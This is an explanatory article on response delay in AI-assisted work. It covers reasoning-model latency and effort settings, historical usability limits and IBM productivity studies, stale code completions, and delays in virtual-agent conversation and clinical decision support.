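# Response Delay in AI-Assisted Work: Waiting, Attention, Satisfaction and Efficiency

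## What response delay is and why reasoning models have more of it

Response delay, or latency, is the time between a person's request to a computer system and the system's response. With AI systems, it ranges from a fraction of a second, when a tool completes a line of code, to about an hour, when an AI works through a long task on its own. Researchers study how these waits affect people's attention, satisfaction and judgement of the answer, and how long the work takes. The subject has become more important with reasoning models, which are language models that generate intermediate working before they answer. This makes their answers slower but often better.

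For example, an office worker asks Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to write a reply of about three quarters of a page to a customer's complaint. With reasoning switched off, the first words appear after 1.1 seconds and the letter is complete after 9.2. She then sends the same request to the same model with reasoning at its highest setting. This time the first words appear after 150 seconds and the letter is complete after 156. The writing was slightly faster the second time, so all of the extra wait came before the first word.

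Those times come from *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, a September 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. They are typical values for an answer of that length, not measurements of this particular letter. Sonnet 5 adapts its reasoning to the request, so a plain letter would probably arrive in well under 156 seconds.

### Tokens, streaming and the delay formula

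A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a chunk of a few characters, often a whole short word. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages, which makes the worker's letter about 500 tokens long. Most chat products show each token as it arrives, which is called streaming. The delay before a streamed response starts can therefore be very different from the delay before it ends.

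Time to first token is the time from sending a request until the first piece of the answer appears. Generation speed is the number of tokens per second after that. Total response time runs from sending the request until the answer is complete. Variability is how much these times differ from one request to the next at the same settings. For a single streamed answer:

total response time = time to first token + answer length ÷ generation speed

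*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first token, after which the answer streamed at 25 tokens a second. At that speed a 500-token answer takes 20 seconds to stream, so the total times are 22, 29 and 40 seconds. A tenfold difference in the initial wait therefore becomes less than a twofold difference in total time. The relative difference is smaller still for a 2,000-token answer, which takes 82 seconds in total with the shortest wait and 100 with the longest.

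Whether the time to the first token or the total time matters depends on what the person does with the answer. Text at 25 tokens a second arrives faster than most people read, so for someone reading prose from the top, the wait mostly ends at the first token. Someone who has to run the finished code, or who wants the figure in the last line, has to wait for the whole answer.

Users wait for the first token even when a model doesn't reason. Epoch AI, a research organisation that timed several models without reasoning, attributes this delay to uploading the request, network time, routing and queueing, processing the prompt and generating the first token itself. A model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so a short prompt adds little delay. Long prompts add more, so a worker who attaches a whole archive of contracts will wait even for a model that is otherwise fast. Epoch AI found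 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took 1.3 seconds to produce its first token for a prompt of about 50,000 tokens (some 75 pages) and 17.4 seconds for one of about 850,000.

### What reasoning adds

A reasoning model generates its working in the same way as its answer, token by token, and the working comes first. So time to first token gains a term:

time to first token = upload, queueing and prompt processing + reasoning tokens ÷ generation speed

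The same calculation can be reversed to estimate how much reasoning the model did before writing the worker's letter. Sonnet 5 generated 79 tokens a second at its highest setting. Subtracting about one second for everything else leaves 149 seconds, which corresponds to roughly 11,800 tokens, or nearly 18 pages of reasoning for an answer of three quarters of a page.

Published speed figures can use the same term for different quantities. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* defines "time to first token" as the time to the first token of any kind. If a model returns its reasoning, that is a reasoning token, which may appear after a second while the answer is still minutes away. The methodology calls the wait for the answer "time to first answer token". On 3 November 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its definition of "output speed" to cover the full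 duration of a request, including the initial wait. Using the new speed in the formula above therefore counts that wait twice. Under the new definition, total response time is the number of output tokens, including reasoning tokens, divided by output speed.

The amount of reasoning a model does is increasingly adjustable, through a setting usually called reasoning effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has five levels. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 13.1 million output tokens at the lowest level and 143.7 million at the highest on the same set of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also has five levels. Its figures in the table are from late November, and the last column shows the average time per task in a benchmark of knowledge work, coding and science.

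| Reasoning effort | Time to first answer token | Output tokens, whole benchmark | Time per benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 s | 10.3 million | 3.1 min |
| Medium (default) | 5.9 s | 18.2 million | 6.6 min |
| High | 36.7 s | 25.6 million | 8.0 min |
| Extra high | 96.5 s | 32.3 million | 9.4 min |
| Maximum | 200.4 s | 54.3 million | 19.2 min |

The step from medium to high is the interesting one. It multiplies the wait for the first word of an answer by six, but it lengthens a benchmark task by only about a fifth. The same click is a big change for someone in a chat and a small one for someone who has handed over a long job. (The higher settings also score better on the benchmark, up to a point.)

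Default settings matter for the same reason. GPT-6 Astra defaults to medium and Claude Opus 5 to high, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the latter's launch. Two workers using different models can therefore have quite different waits even if they never open the settings menu.

Setting a reasoning model to low effort removes most of the extra delay. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model began answering after 2.3 seconds at its lowest effort level, which is close to what a model without reasoning needs. A reasoning model's delay therefore depends on how much reasoning it is asked to do.

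These numbers go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis listed 352 seconds to the first answer token for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in September, and 200 seconds in late November. Part of that drop may come from a change in method, because the company estimated the delay from average reasoning length until November and has timed it directly since. Providers are also working to shorten the wait by using fewer tokens and generating them faster. OpenAI has already replaced the model with GPT-6.2 Astra, which according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* does better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. At the same speed, that means a shorter wait. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast, at twice the price per token.

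These figures also differ somewhat from the delays an office worker sees. The company sends its test requests from a Google data centre in the United States, under constant load, and averages over several kinds of prompt, some of them 100,000 tokens long. A chat product may start answering a short question sooner, while a busy corporate network adds time. Each figure is also a mean of medians over five days, which hides variability, including the occasional very slow response that may be the one a user remembers.

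### Completions, chat and agents

Delays this different in length put people in different situations, and a finding from one need not hold in the next.

People keep typing while they wait for a code or text completion, so it has to arrive in under a second. This is technically feasible. In July 2026, the quickest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* started responding after 0.35 seconds, and the fastest generator produced 939 tokens a second, enough to write the worker's whole letter in just over half a second. A completion is far shorter than a letter, so nearly all of its delay is time to first token.

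In chat, the wait lasts from a few seconds to tens of seconds. After asking a question, the person stops working on it and can watch the screen or look elsewhere. The familiar usability limits of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds come from older systems whose waits were this long or shorter. The wait with GPT-6 Astra stays under 10 seconds at low and medium effort but is far longer at high effort.

Agents take minutes or longer. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools, before it reports back. Each step contains a model response with its own first-token delay and its own reasoning, and then a tool has to run: a search, a test suite, a web page that loads slowly. The run time is the sum over all steps:

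run time = (response time + tool time) for step 1 + the same for step 2 + ... up to the last step

Nobody knows at the start how many steps an agent will take. If a test fails, the agent tries a repair and runs the test again, which adds to the total delay. Artificial Analysis's benchmark timings of multi-step sessions leave out part of this delay because they exclude the time that tools take to run.

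OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task when it operates a computer's screen and programs, compared with about 75 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are simulated timings on a benchmark. The Decoder reports usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which the median stretch of work without human intervention lasted around 45 seconds. The longest stretches, one in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, at least sixty times the median. Agents have changed a lot since January, so the spread is more informative than the exact times.

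People who use agents notice this variation. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company, all of whom used agents daily. The participants found it very hard to predict how long a run would take; one said that an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Interviews with twelve people at one company can't show how common the problem is, but the participants were describing their own work rather than a laboratory task, and their account agrees with the Claude Code data. In ordinary chat with reasoning off, delays vary very little. Even in Epoch AI's noisier runs, half of Sonnet 5's responses to 100,000-token prompts started within about a third of a second of the median.

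People using chat can face much the same kind of wait as people using agents. At maximum effort, a chat model takes over three minutes to begin answering a question.

### Four outcomes that come apart

Asking whether a delay is a problem can mean asking about at least four things. Perceived wait is how long the delay feels, rather than how long it lasts. Satisfaction is how content the person is with the exchange. Perceived quality is how good the person thinks the answer is, rather than how good it is. Time per accepted result is all the human time spent prompting, waiting, checking and retrying to get a usable result. Studies often measure one of these, and readers then mistake the result for a finding about another.

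Satisfaction and efficiency can move in opposite directions. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, 240 crowdworkers did writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o, waiting 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer. Those who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful and more useful than those who waited 2 seconds did, even though each answer took up to 18 seconds longer to arrive. The logs showed no matching change in behaviour, such as how often people prompted. The crowdworkers had little at stake in the slogans and emails they produced, so it is unclear whether people busy with their own work would rate slow answers as favourably.

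People's experience of waiting can improve in some ways and worsen in others. Pu and colleagues gave sixteen people a second chat window in which they could think through the task while an agent was running. The participants felt less scattered and more involved in the work, but they reported a higher mental workload. A questionnaire that measured only one of these effects would have missed the mixed result.

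The length of a single wait predicts time per accepted result worse than it predicts any other outcome. Suppose the office worker gets each answer in 22 seconds but has to ask three times before she can use one. She waits 66 seconds in total, reads three drafts and rewrites her request twice. A slower model that took 40 seconds to write a letter she could send unchanged would have saved her time. If the first quick draft was already good enough, the slower model would have made her wait 18 seconds longer for no benefit, though she may still rate its letter as more thoughtful.

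## The 0.1, 1 and 10 second limits, and whether delay costs more than its length

Designers of interactive software have worked for decades with three limits on response delay. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous. If it takes up to 1 second, the user notices the delay but keeps her train of thought. If it takes up to 10 seconds, she can still keep her mind on the task, though the wait is unpleasant. Jakob Nielsen, a usability consultant, popularised these limits in 1993 and restated them in *Time Scales of UX* (2024). In *The Need for Speed in AI* (2023), he argued that they apply unchanged to AI tools because they depend on the human brain, not the technology.

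By that standard, Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly too slow even with reasoning switched off, since it takes 1.1 seconds to start a letter, and a model reasoning at high effort is far too slow. How much this matters depends on where the limits came from, and on whether people lose more working time to a delay than the delay itself lasts, a bolder claim made at IBM in 1982.

### Where the three limits come from

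The 0.1, 1 and 10 second limits go back to *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (1968) by Robert B. Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM. Miller listed 17 kinds of exchange between a person and a computer and estimated an acceptable delay for nearly all of them, rather than proposing three limits. He thought a key should respond within 0.1 seconds, the first lines of the next page of a text should appear within 1 second, and the answer to a routine look-up should appear within 2. An engineer who runs a short program may stay in a problem-solving frame of mind for 15 seconds. A designer who has just finished working out an idea will wait a minute or two.

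The estimates differ so much because Miller thought the harm depends on what the person is holding in short-term memory. Someone looking up a telephone number has to remember the name until she finds the number, and can then forget the name. Psychologists call this sense of completion closure. A delay before closure is harmful because the person may forget what she was trying to remember, while a delay after closure does much less harm. So Miller's general rule was that waits of more than two seconds should come only after closure. He also wanted computers to hold back error messages for two seconds, so that users could finish their thought before the interruption.

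Miller also expected efficiency to drop in steps as delays grow. Once a person's attention has moved to something else, a ten-second wait may be no better for some tasks than a wait of one minute or five. He wrote that if a delay exceeds 15 seconds, the system should free the user to do other things and let her collect the answer when it suits her.

Stuart Card and colleagues used times of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds to tune an experimental 3D display, and explained each one in *Information Visualization Using 3D Interactive Animation* (Robertson, Card and Mackinlay, 1993). A screen has to redraw at least every 0.1 seconds for movement to look continuous. A person needs about a second to respond to something unexpected, and in conversation a listener who takes longer fills the gap with an "uh-huh". A user should be able to complete an elementary task in ten seconds, or "say, 5 to 30".

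The last of these describes how long the user is busy, whereas Nielsen's 10-second limit describes how long people can concentrate while nothing happens. That limit is also longer than Miller would have allowed. He thought that a standard delay of ten seconds would already prevent the continuous thought that sustained problem solving needs.

Miller called his figures "the best calculated guesses by the author" and asked for tests with practised users doing real work. He cited laboratory findings, for example on how well people can tell apart two intervals between clicks, but none came from a test of whether work suffers at the limits he gave. In *Magic numbers* (2018), Gilles Dubuc, an engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, traced the citations and concluded that neither Miller nor Nielsen had run an experiment to establish the limits.

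The 0.1-second limit is the easiest to check, and Dubuc cites an experiment by Forch and colleagues (2017) that tested it. Twenty students used a mouse, and the shortest delay each noticed ranged from 34 to 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 65. Most would therefore have noticed a delay of 0.1 seconds. Those who often played action games tended to notice shorter delays.

The limits of 1 and 10 seconds are based on informed judgement. They may still be roughly right for many tasks, but such rules seem too simple in light of Miller's list, because the same person tolerates a delay of one second when turning a page and a minute or more after finishing an idea.

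### The claim that a delay costs more than its length

Walter Doherty and Arvind Thadhani, who both worked at IBM, were interested in output and not in how a wait feels. Doherty and Thadhani (1982), in *The Economic Value of Rapid Response Time*, built on observations that Doherty had published with Richard Kelisky three years earlier. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person working at a terminal has the next few actions already in mind, and a delay disrupts that sequence.
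2. After the delay, the person has to rethink what comes next and so needs longer to act.
3. Shortening the delay therefore saves the delay itself plus some of the person's own time.

They measured work in transactions, each made up of one command from the user and the system's reply. The delay runs until the reply is complete. The first two columns of the table are their figures for programmers. Dividing an hour by the number of transactions gives the third column, and subtracting the delay from that gives the fourth.

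| Delay to end of reply | Transactions per hour | Time per transaction | Person's own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 180 | 20.0 s | 17.0 s |
| 2.0 s | 208 | 17.3 s | 15.3 s |
| 1.0 s | 252 | 14.3 s | 13.3 s |
| 0.6 s | 279 | 12.9 s | 12.3 s |
| 0.3 s | 371 | 9.7 s | 9.4 s |

Between the top and bottom rows, the computer's response time fell by 2.7 seconds, but each transaction became 10.3 seconds shorter because the programmers also took 7.6 seconds less. Their transaction rate rose by 106%. If they had still taken 17 seconds each time, the faster computer would have raised it by only 16%.

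Cutting the delay from 0.6 to 0.3 seconds saves 2.9 seconds of the person's own time, more than a third of the total. Losing one's train of thought probably doesn't fully explain this saving, because a train of thought should survive either delay, both being well under a second. People who get near-instant replies may also give more and smaller commands, each needing less thought.

The commands themselves could also explain part of the pattern, because a command that takes the computer longer, such as compiling a large program, often gives the programmer more to read afterwards. Slow replies and long pauses would then go together even if nobody had forgotten anything. Assigning delays at random would separate these explanations, but Doherty and Thadhani don't report doing this for these figures. They were also making a business case for buying bigger computers, which IBM sold.

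A popular design rule, the Doherty threshold, sets the requirement for response time at 400 milliseconds. Laws of UX's *Doherty Threshold* credits Doherty and Thadani with setting that requirement, but their brief names no such threshold, and in their figures the transaction rate is still rising as response time falls to 0.3 seconds.

### Whether people really slow down

*System Response Time, Operator Productivity and Job Satisfaction* (1983), by Raymond Barber and Henry Lucas, provides better evidence from a field experiment with clerks at a large utility in the American Midwest. The clerks used terminals to prepare orders for telephone circuits, a fairly complex job with many steps. Barber and Lucas had the average delay on 19 terminals raised from about 6 seconds to 14 for four days, without telling the clerks or their supervisors. They then fitted equations to 1,174 person-days of records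 from these and other terminals.

For a clerk who is active at the terminal for 200 minutes a day, the equations give 269 transactions at a 6-second delay and about 208 at 14 seconds, or 45 and 58 seconds per transaction. The extra 8 seconds of delay added 13 seconds to each transaction, so the clerks themselves took about 5 seconds longer.

So the IBM claim still holds, but the effect is much smaller. The clerks lost roughly 0.6 seconds of their own time for each second of delay, compared with 2.8 for the programmers. The difference may come from the work, the range of delays or the method. The clerks' figure also comes partly from ordinary day-to-day variation in delay, since only 19 terminals had their delay changed deliberately.

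Barber and Lucas mention several earlier studies in which people took longer to act after longer delays. The only subjects in one of these studies were the lead researcher and three associates.

Doherty and Thadhani's best example is the National Institutes of Health, a US research agency. As the number of simultaneous users grew from 300 to almost 400, the computer's average response time rose to 4 seconds, and the average work session lengthened from 32 minutes to 48. Each session still had about 90 transactions. Ninety waits of 4 seconds add up to 6 minutes, so the waits can explain at most 6 of the 16 extra minutes, even if the computer had previously answered instantly. The other 10 minutes are consistent with people slowing down. However, each session also included two batch jobs, which the computer ran separately and probably finished later when it was crowded.

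### More transactions, but how much more work?

A transaction can be a mistake, or the correction of a mistake. Barber and Lucas dealt with this by counting the transactions that the system rejected as errors and subtracting them from the total. These are their daily figures for a clerk with 200 active minutes:

| Average delay | All transactions | Rejected as errors | Usable transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
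| 4 s | 287 | 49 | 238 |
| 8 s | 252 | 28 | 224 |
| 12 s | 222 | 16 | 206 |
| 16 s | 195 | 26 | 169 |
| 20 s | 171 | 43 | 128 |

Cutting the delay from 12 seconds to 4 gives 65 more transactions a day, an increase of 29%. Half of the extra transactions are errors, so usable output rises by only 16%. Lengthening the delay from 12 seconds to 20 is much worse, because the clerks complete fewer transactions and get more of them wrong.

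Barber and Lucas thought that clerks checked their entries more carefully as delays grew towards 12 seconds, since a mistake meant waiting twice. They suggested that clerks lost their place when delays were longer than that. A referee of the paper offered a simpler explanation for the improvement up to 12 seconds: people match the system's pace, so they hurry when it is fast. Shneiderman's 1984 review of experiments, *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers*, also describes this tendency. The records don't show which explanation is right, because they contain the errors but not the reasons for them. Barber and Lucas expected the turning point to differ on other systems, so 12 seconds, like 10, is not a universal limit.

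The slow days also made the clerks less satisfied with their tasks and with the computer system, but their ratings of co-workers and supervisors improved. The clerks had started reporting the fault immediately, and Barber and Lucas thought the extra contact explained the better ratings.

In laboratory experiments on strain by Kuhmann and other psychologists, as summarised by Tan and colleagues, waits of about 2 seconds can raise arousal and make people less accurate, while waits of 8 to 9 seconds increase strain and frustration. As with the clerks, both short and long delays cause problems, though the range is different. A review by Dabrowski and Munson, also as described by Tan and colleagues, helps explain why no single limit suits every task. Dragging or scrolling needs feedback within about 0.2 seconds because the person is steering the movement as it happens. In tasks that work like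 a conversation, a short pause can feel like ordinary turn-taking.

Some of the IBM cases did measure finished work. At one laboratory, engineers completed a fixed job, the wiring of a circuit card, in 66 minutes instead of 82 when the delay fell from 0.6 seconds to 0.25. The saving is real, but the engineers themselves may not have worked any faster. If the job took about 2,700 transactions, saving 0.35 seconds on each would account for all 16 minutes. That would be 2,000 to 2,500 transactions an hour, a plausible rate for IBM's graphics terminals.

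A team of programmers at Portsmouth, England, finished a project in 18.7 programmer-months when IBM had estimated 30.8. Testers also found fewer than half as many faults, relative to the program's size, as in the team's previous project. The programmers' average delay had fallen from 2.3 seconds to 0.84, but IBM had also given each of them an individual terminal, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the shorter delay.

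The least convincing case involves five parts forecasters who used a faster database for half a day. Their rate rose from 99 to 336 transactions an hour. Doherty and Thadhani call this a 339% increase, but it is actually 239%, and nobody checked whether the forecasts improved.

*The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis* (Liu and Heer, 2014) reports a controlled experiment that added 500 milliseconds of delay while people explored data through interactive charts and talked aloud about what they saw. With the delay, people interacted less, looked at less of the dataset, and made observations, drew generalisations and formed hypotheses at a lower rate. The rate of observations is a better indication of what people learn from their work than a count of commands, though a higher rate doesn't guarantee a better analysis.

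This result fits a prediction of Miller's that has received less attention than his limits. He expected that people whose computers answered too slowly for conversation would still finish their tasks, but would leave many questions unasked and many promising alternatives unexamined. Measuring only how long the tasks took would miss that loss. The delay in Liu and Heer's experiment was only half a second, so a system can meet the 1-second limit and still be too slow for some kinds of thinking.

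### What carries over to a chat with an AI system

The programmers spent 9 to 17 seconds of their own time on each transaction. Someone who asks an AI for a letter may spend a minute writing the request and a minute and a half reading the result. If she waits 20 seconds for the answer to start, the whole exchange takes 170 seconds. Cutting the wait to 2 seconds saves 18 seconds, or about 11% of the total.

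How much more she saves depends on whether she also speeds up. She would save about another 11 seconds if she responded to delay like the clerks, or about 50 if she responded like the programmers. Neither rate was measured in a chat, and the extra saving would probably be 11 seconds or less, partly because Tan and colleagues found no change in prompting across this same range of waits.

Another reason is that she has less to forget. Her request is written out on the screen, and sending it gives her something like Miller's closure. She also can't have planned her next few actions in much detail, because they depend on what the AI writes. There are fewer exchanges, too. An extra second of delay per transaction added a minute and a half to a session of about 90 transactions at the National Institutes of Health, but it adds only three seconds over three exchanges with an AI.

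The old findings should hold better when a chat turns into a series of quick corrections. Suppose the worker has read the draft and wants a friendlier opening, a shorter second paragraph and no mention of a refund. If she asks for these changes one at a time, she has to remember the remaining ones, and each request takes a few seconds to type, much as in the old transactions. A slow answer could then make her forget the refund or decide that the second paragraph is good enough. She can avoid most of the problem by putting all three changes in one message.

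Liu and Heer's result probably applies to similar work, such as exploring sales figures by asking an AI for one chart after another, where delays might lead the analyst to stop asking. The result applies less well to a request for a finished report, where the analyst doesn't steer each step.

Miller's paper also contains an early argument for streaming. He wrote that if a user asks about three products, the computer can show the first result within four seconds and each later result within four seconds of the previous one, because the user needs time to take in each one. But most of the old studies can't show whether the start or the end of a response matters more, because the terminals usually displayed a whole screen at once.

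For long waits, Miller's 15-second line is more useful than Nielsen's 10-second limit because Miller also advises letting the user do something else. Nielsen has reached a similar position on agents in *Slow AI* (2025), which describes runs of hours or days as a return to batch processing, in which users no longer take turns with the computer and forget the context while they wait. If Miller was right that the effects of delay come in steps, cutting a model's response time from 200 seconds to 100 doesn't bring back the user's train of thought, but cutting it from 20 seconds to 2 might, even though that saves far less time.

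## Suggestions that arrive too late to use

The problems described so far mostly grow with the delay. But an answer can also become useless all at once if the person acts before it arrives. Suppose the office worker asks an AI to check her letter for promises the company can't keep, but sends the letter after a minute without waiting for the result. If a correct warning arrives after 30 seconds, she can fix the letter, but if it arrives after 70 seconds, she has to write another one.

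Timeliness is whether a suggestion arrives while it can still change what the person does. That period is the suggestion's window. It closes when the person takes the step in question, or changes the situation so that the suggestion no longer fits. A suggestion is in time if:

delay + time to take it in < time until the person acts

The delay lasts until the part of the response the user needs has arrived. A faster system shortens this delay but doesn't change when the user needs the response. A code completion that takes three quarters of a second is often too late, while an agent can take 40 minutes to write a briefing for tomorrow's meeting and still be in time.

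### How a code completion goes stale

A completion tool sends the model the code around the cursor, and the model predicts what comes next. If the programmer keeps typing before the prediction arrives, the prediction is based on outdated code. For example, she might pause after "total =" and then type "max(" while the model is generating "sum(prices)".

Meta's internal tool, CodeCompose, discards a suggestion as soon as the programmer types another character or moves the cursor, according to *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024). Someone typing 40 words a minute presses a key about every 0.3 seconds, so a suggestion that takes 0.28 seconds barely fits between two keystrokes, and one that takes 2 seconds appears only if the programmer pauses for at least that long. The share of suggestions that appear is roughly the share of pauses that last longer than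 the delay.

Meta ran into this problem in 2023, when it began offering programmers suggestions several lines long. These took a median of 2 seconds to appear, and programmers kept typing in the meantime, so each programmer saw far fewer suggestions. Engineers then cut the median delay to 0.75 seconds for the long suggestions and from 0.44 seconds to 0.28 for single lines. The number of characters that programmers accepted rose by 16%.

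They also put a small spinner next to the cursor while a long suggestion was on its way. Before that, programmers couldn't tell whether a suggestion was coming or the tool had decided not to make one. The spinner gives them a reason to stop typing, so that the suggestion can still be used when it arrives. By the end of August, programmers were seeing nearly as many suggestions as before. The spinner and the faster model both contributed, so it is hard to separate their effects.

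A more recent test comes closer to isolating the effect of delay. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), from Microsoft, reports randomised experiments on people using Copilot in their own work. Copilot speeds up its model by guessing how the response will begin, so that the model can check several tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. One group got the same model with worse guesses, which made suggestions take 11.4% longer to appear. Programmers in this group saw 8.4% fewer suggestions and accepted 7.9% fewer.

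The two falls are almost equal, so the programmers were about as likely to accept a suggestion once they saw it. This is consistent with the delay making suggestions arrive too late, rather than making people like them less. But the slower version's responses were also about 13% shorter in tokens, so delay wasn't the only difference. The amount of accepted code still in place after 30 seconds fell by only 2.7%, which could be chance, so some of the lost suggestions may not have been worth much.

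*Diff Diffusion* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from ByteDance. A new model cut the median delay by 39% in production, and the number of lines accepted per programmer rose by 9.6%, while the acceptance rate stayed about the same. But ByteDance had replaced the whole model, so the extra lines may be due to better suggestions as well as faster ones.

### Why the acceptance rate can mislead

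Companies often judge completion tools by their acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. This is a poor measure of timeliness because a suggestion that arrives too late never enters the calculation. At Meta, 47% of the suggestions that the model generated never appeared on screen. At JetBrains, which makes programming software, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, put the share that does appear at 31%, and programmers accept 31% of those. So only about one generated completion in ten ends up in the code. (Lateness explains only part of the loss, since such tools also hold back suggestions that look poor.)

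A faster tool can have a lower acceptance rate even though programmers accept more suggestions overall. One of Meta's improvements cut the median delay by 29%. Programmers then saw 26% more suggestions and accepted 17% more, so the acceptance rate fell slightly. If they had been accepting 29 in every 100, which is about the usual rate at Meta, they would now accept 34 out of 126, or about 5 of the 26 extra suggestions. Dunay and colleagues think the extra suggestions appeared at less promising moments, for example one character after the programmer had rejected the previous suggestion.

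Developers can also accept more suggestions when a tool deliberately waits before making them. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, followed nine developers at a Russian university who used an experimental assistant in their daily work. At first it made a suggestion after every keystroke, and the developers accepted 4.9%. When it waited for a pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, they accepted 15.4%. When it adjusted the pause to how often they had recently accepted suggestions, they accepted 18.6%. Rejections made within 0.3 seconds, presumably without reading, fell from 8.3% of suggestions to 0.3%.

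This result is consistent with the findings from Meta and Copilot, where extra delay did harm, because the delays happened at different times. Al Awad and colleagues' assistant waited before it asked the model, so the model saw the code as it stood once the developer had stopped typing. A delay after the request gives the code time to change. Waiting for a pause also avoids suggestions that come too early, while the programmer is still typing and doesn't want to read.

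I would not put much weight on the tripling, though. Despite the higher rate, the developers accepted fewer suggestions in the last phase (192) than in the first (267). Even these counts are only roughly comparable, because the phases differed in length and use. All the developers also went through the phases in the same order, and most had not used such a tool before, so practice may have helped.

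Copilot also deliberately waits 200 milliseconds before showing a follow-up suggestion it has already stored, so as not to interrupt the programmer's typing. Removing this pause made suggestions appear 8.9% sooner on average but did not clearly increase acceptance, and Microsoft kept the pause. The data were consistent with anything from a 17% fall to a 7% rise in accepted suggestions.

Copilot sometimes showed a suggestion again in a different form after a programmer had ignored it and moved on. A second Copilot experiment blocked these repeats, which cut the number of suggestions that programmers dismissed by 22%, with no significant change in how many they accepted. Suggestions took 4% longer to appear on average.

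### How much time programmers spend waiting

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) measured how long people waited for Copilot's suggestions. In the study, 21 software engineers, researchers and interns used Copilot for a programming task. Immediately afterwards, they watched a recording of their session and labelled each stretch with what they had been doing, such as writing new code, checking a suggestion or waiting for one.

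Participants spent 4.2% of the average session waiting for suggestions and 22.4% checking them. In a session of average length, just over 12 minutes, that is about half a minute of waiting and two and three-quarter minutes of checking. Much of the waiting seems to have been deliberate. After writing a comment to prompt Copilot for particular code, participants then waited for the suggestion about a quarter of the time.

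Mozannar and colleagues propose time spent waiting as a measure of the real impact of latency. This measure misses suggestions that came too late, because a programmer who keeps typing hasn't waited, and Copilot's logs recorded only the suggestions it displayed. A slower tool could even appear to have less impact if people gave up waiting for it. Each stretch of time also had only one label, so a short wait during a stretch of typing could go uncounted. The participants program at work, but the tasks were set exercises, half of the participants were new to Copilot, and the version dates from August 2022. The 4.2% is therefore a rough figure for that period and not an estimate for today's tools.

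### Spoken conversation

In conversation, a reply comes too late once the other person has given up on an answer, repeated the question or changed the subject. People usually answer each other in under a second, and a silence of more than four seconds can suggest the conversation has broken down, according to earlier research that Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) review in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*.

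Their own experiment had 54 participants from a university, with an average age of 22. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, they talked to nine computer-generated characters in a shop, a hotel and a museum, for example to return a shirt. A language model produced the replies. The characters began to speak 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds after the participant had finished. During the wait, participants got no signal, a loading icon with a sound, or a thinking gesture with a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see...". Each participant met every combination of delay and signal once and rated each character afterwards.

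Without fillers, each increase in delay made the characters seem slower to respond. Participants were also less engaged, felt more awkward, found the character less competent and were less willing to talk to it again when the delay was 6.5 seconds rather than 1.5. When asked for their least favourite character, 33 of the 54 participants chose one that had taken 6.5 seconds to respond, compared with the 18 expected by chance.

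Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above 4 seconds make the experience worse. This is reasonable, but the experiment tested only three delays (1.5, 4 and 6.5 seconds), too few to locate a limit that precisely. The characters already seemed slower at 4 seconds than at 1.5. Of the other ratings, only engagement differed significantly between 4 and 6.5 seconds.

With delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds, the natural fillers made the characters seem quicker to respond but didn't significantly improve any other rating. The loading icon and sound had no significant effect. Even so, 35 participants preferred the natural fillers for future applications.

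The participants were having conversations in virtual reality rather than working, and they could take as long as they liked. An answer after 6.5 seconds was unpleasant but still usable, so the experiment is better evidence about satisfaction than about timeliness. At work, how long an answer stays useful often depends on other people. If someone in a meeting asks an assistant for last quarter's sales, the answer has to come before the group moves on to the next item, and a friendly "hmm" can keep the group waiting only for a limited time.

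### Clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors and nurses information or advice about a patient while they work, such as a warning that two drugs interact. Its designers have long worried about delay. In 2003, David Bates and colleagues wrote ten "commandments" for making these systems effective, based on their experience of building them. *Theory of radiologist interaction with instant messaging decision support tools* lists the first as "Speed is Everything" and the second as anticipating what clinicians need and delivering it in real time.

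Later work puts more emphasis on timing. *The Need for Clinical Decision Support Integrated with the Electronic Health Record*, a 2013 review, cites a finding by Kawamoto and colleagues that decision support succeeded more than 90% of the time when it appeared automatically, at the time and place of care, and recommended an action, but less than half the time when any of these features was missing. The comparison doesn't show how much timing contributed on its own. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* (2012) cites a review of prescribing systems that named the limited relevance and timeliness of messages as a barrier to their use.

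Language models could help with part of this. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* (2025) notes that alerts based on fixed rules often come at a bad time, whereas a clinician can consult a language model whenever she has a question. She still has to wait for the answer, though. This evidence comes from experience and reviews rather than from experiments that varied an AI tool's delay, so it supports giving advice before the decision but not any particular limit in seconds.

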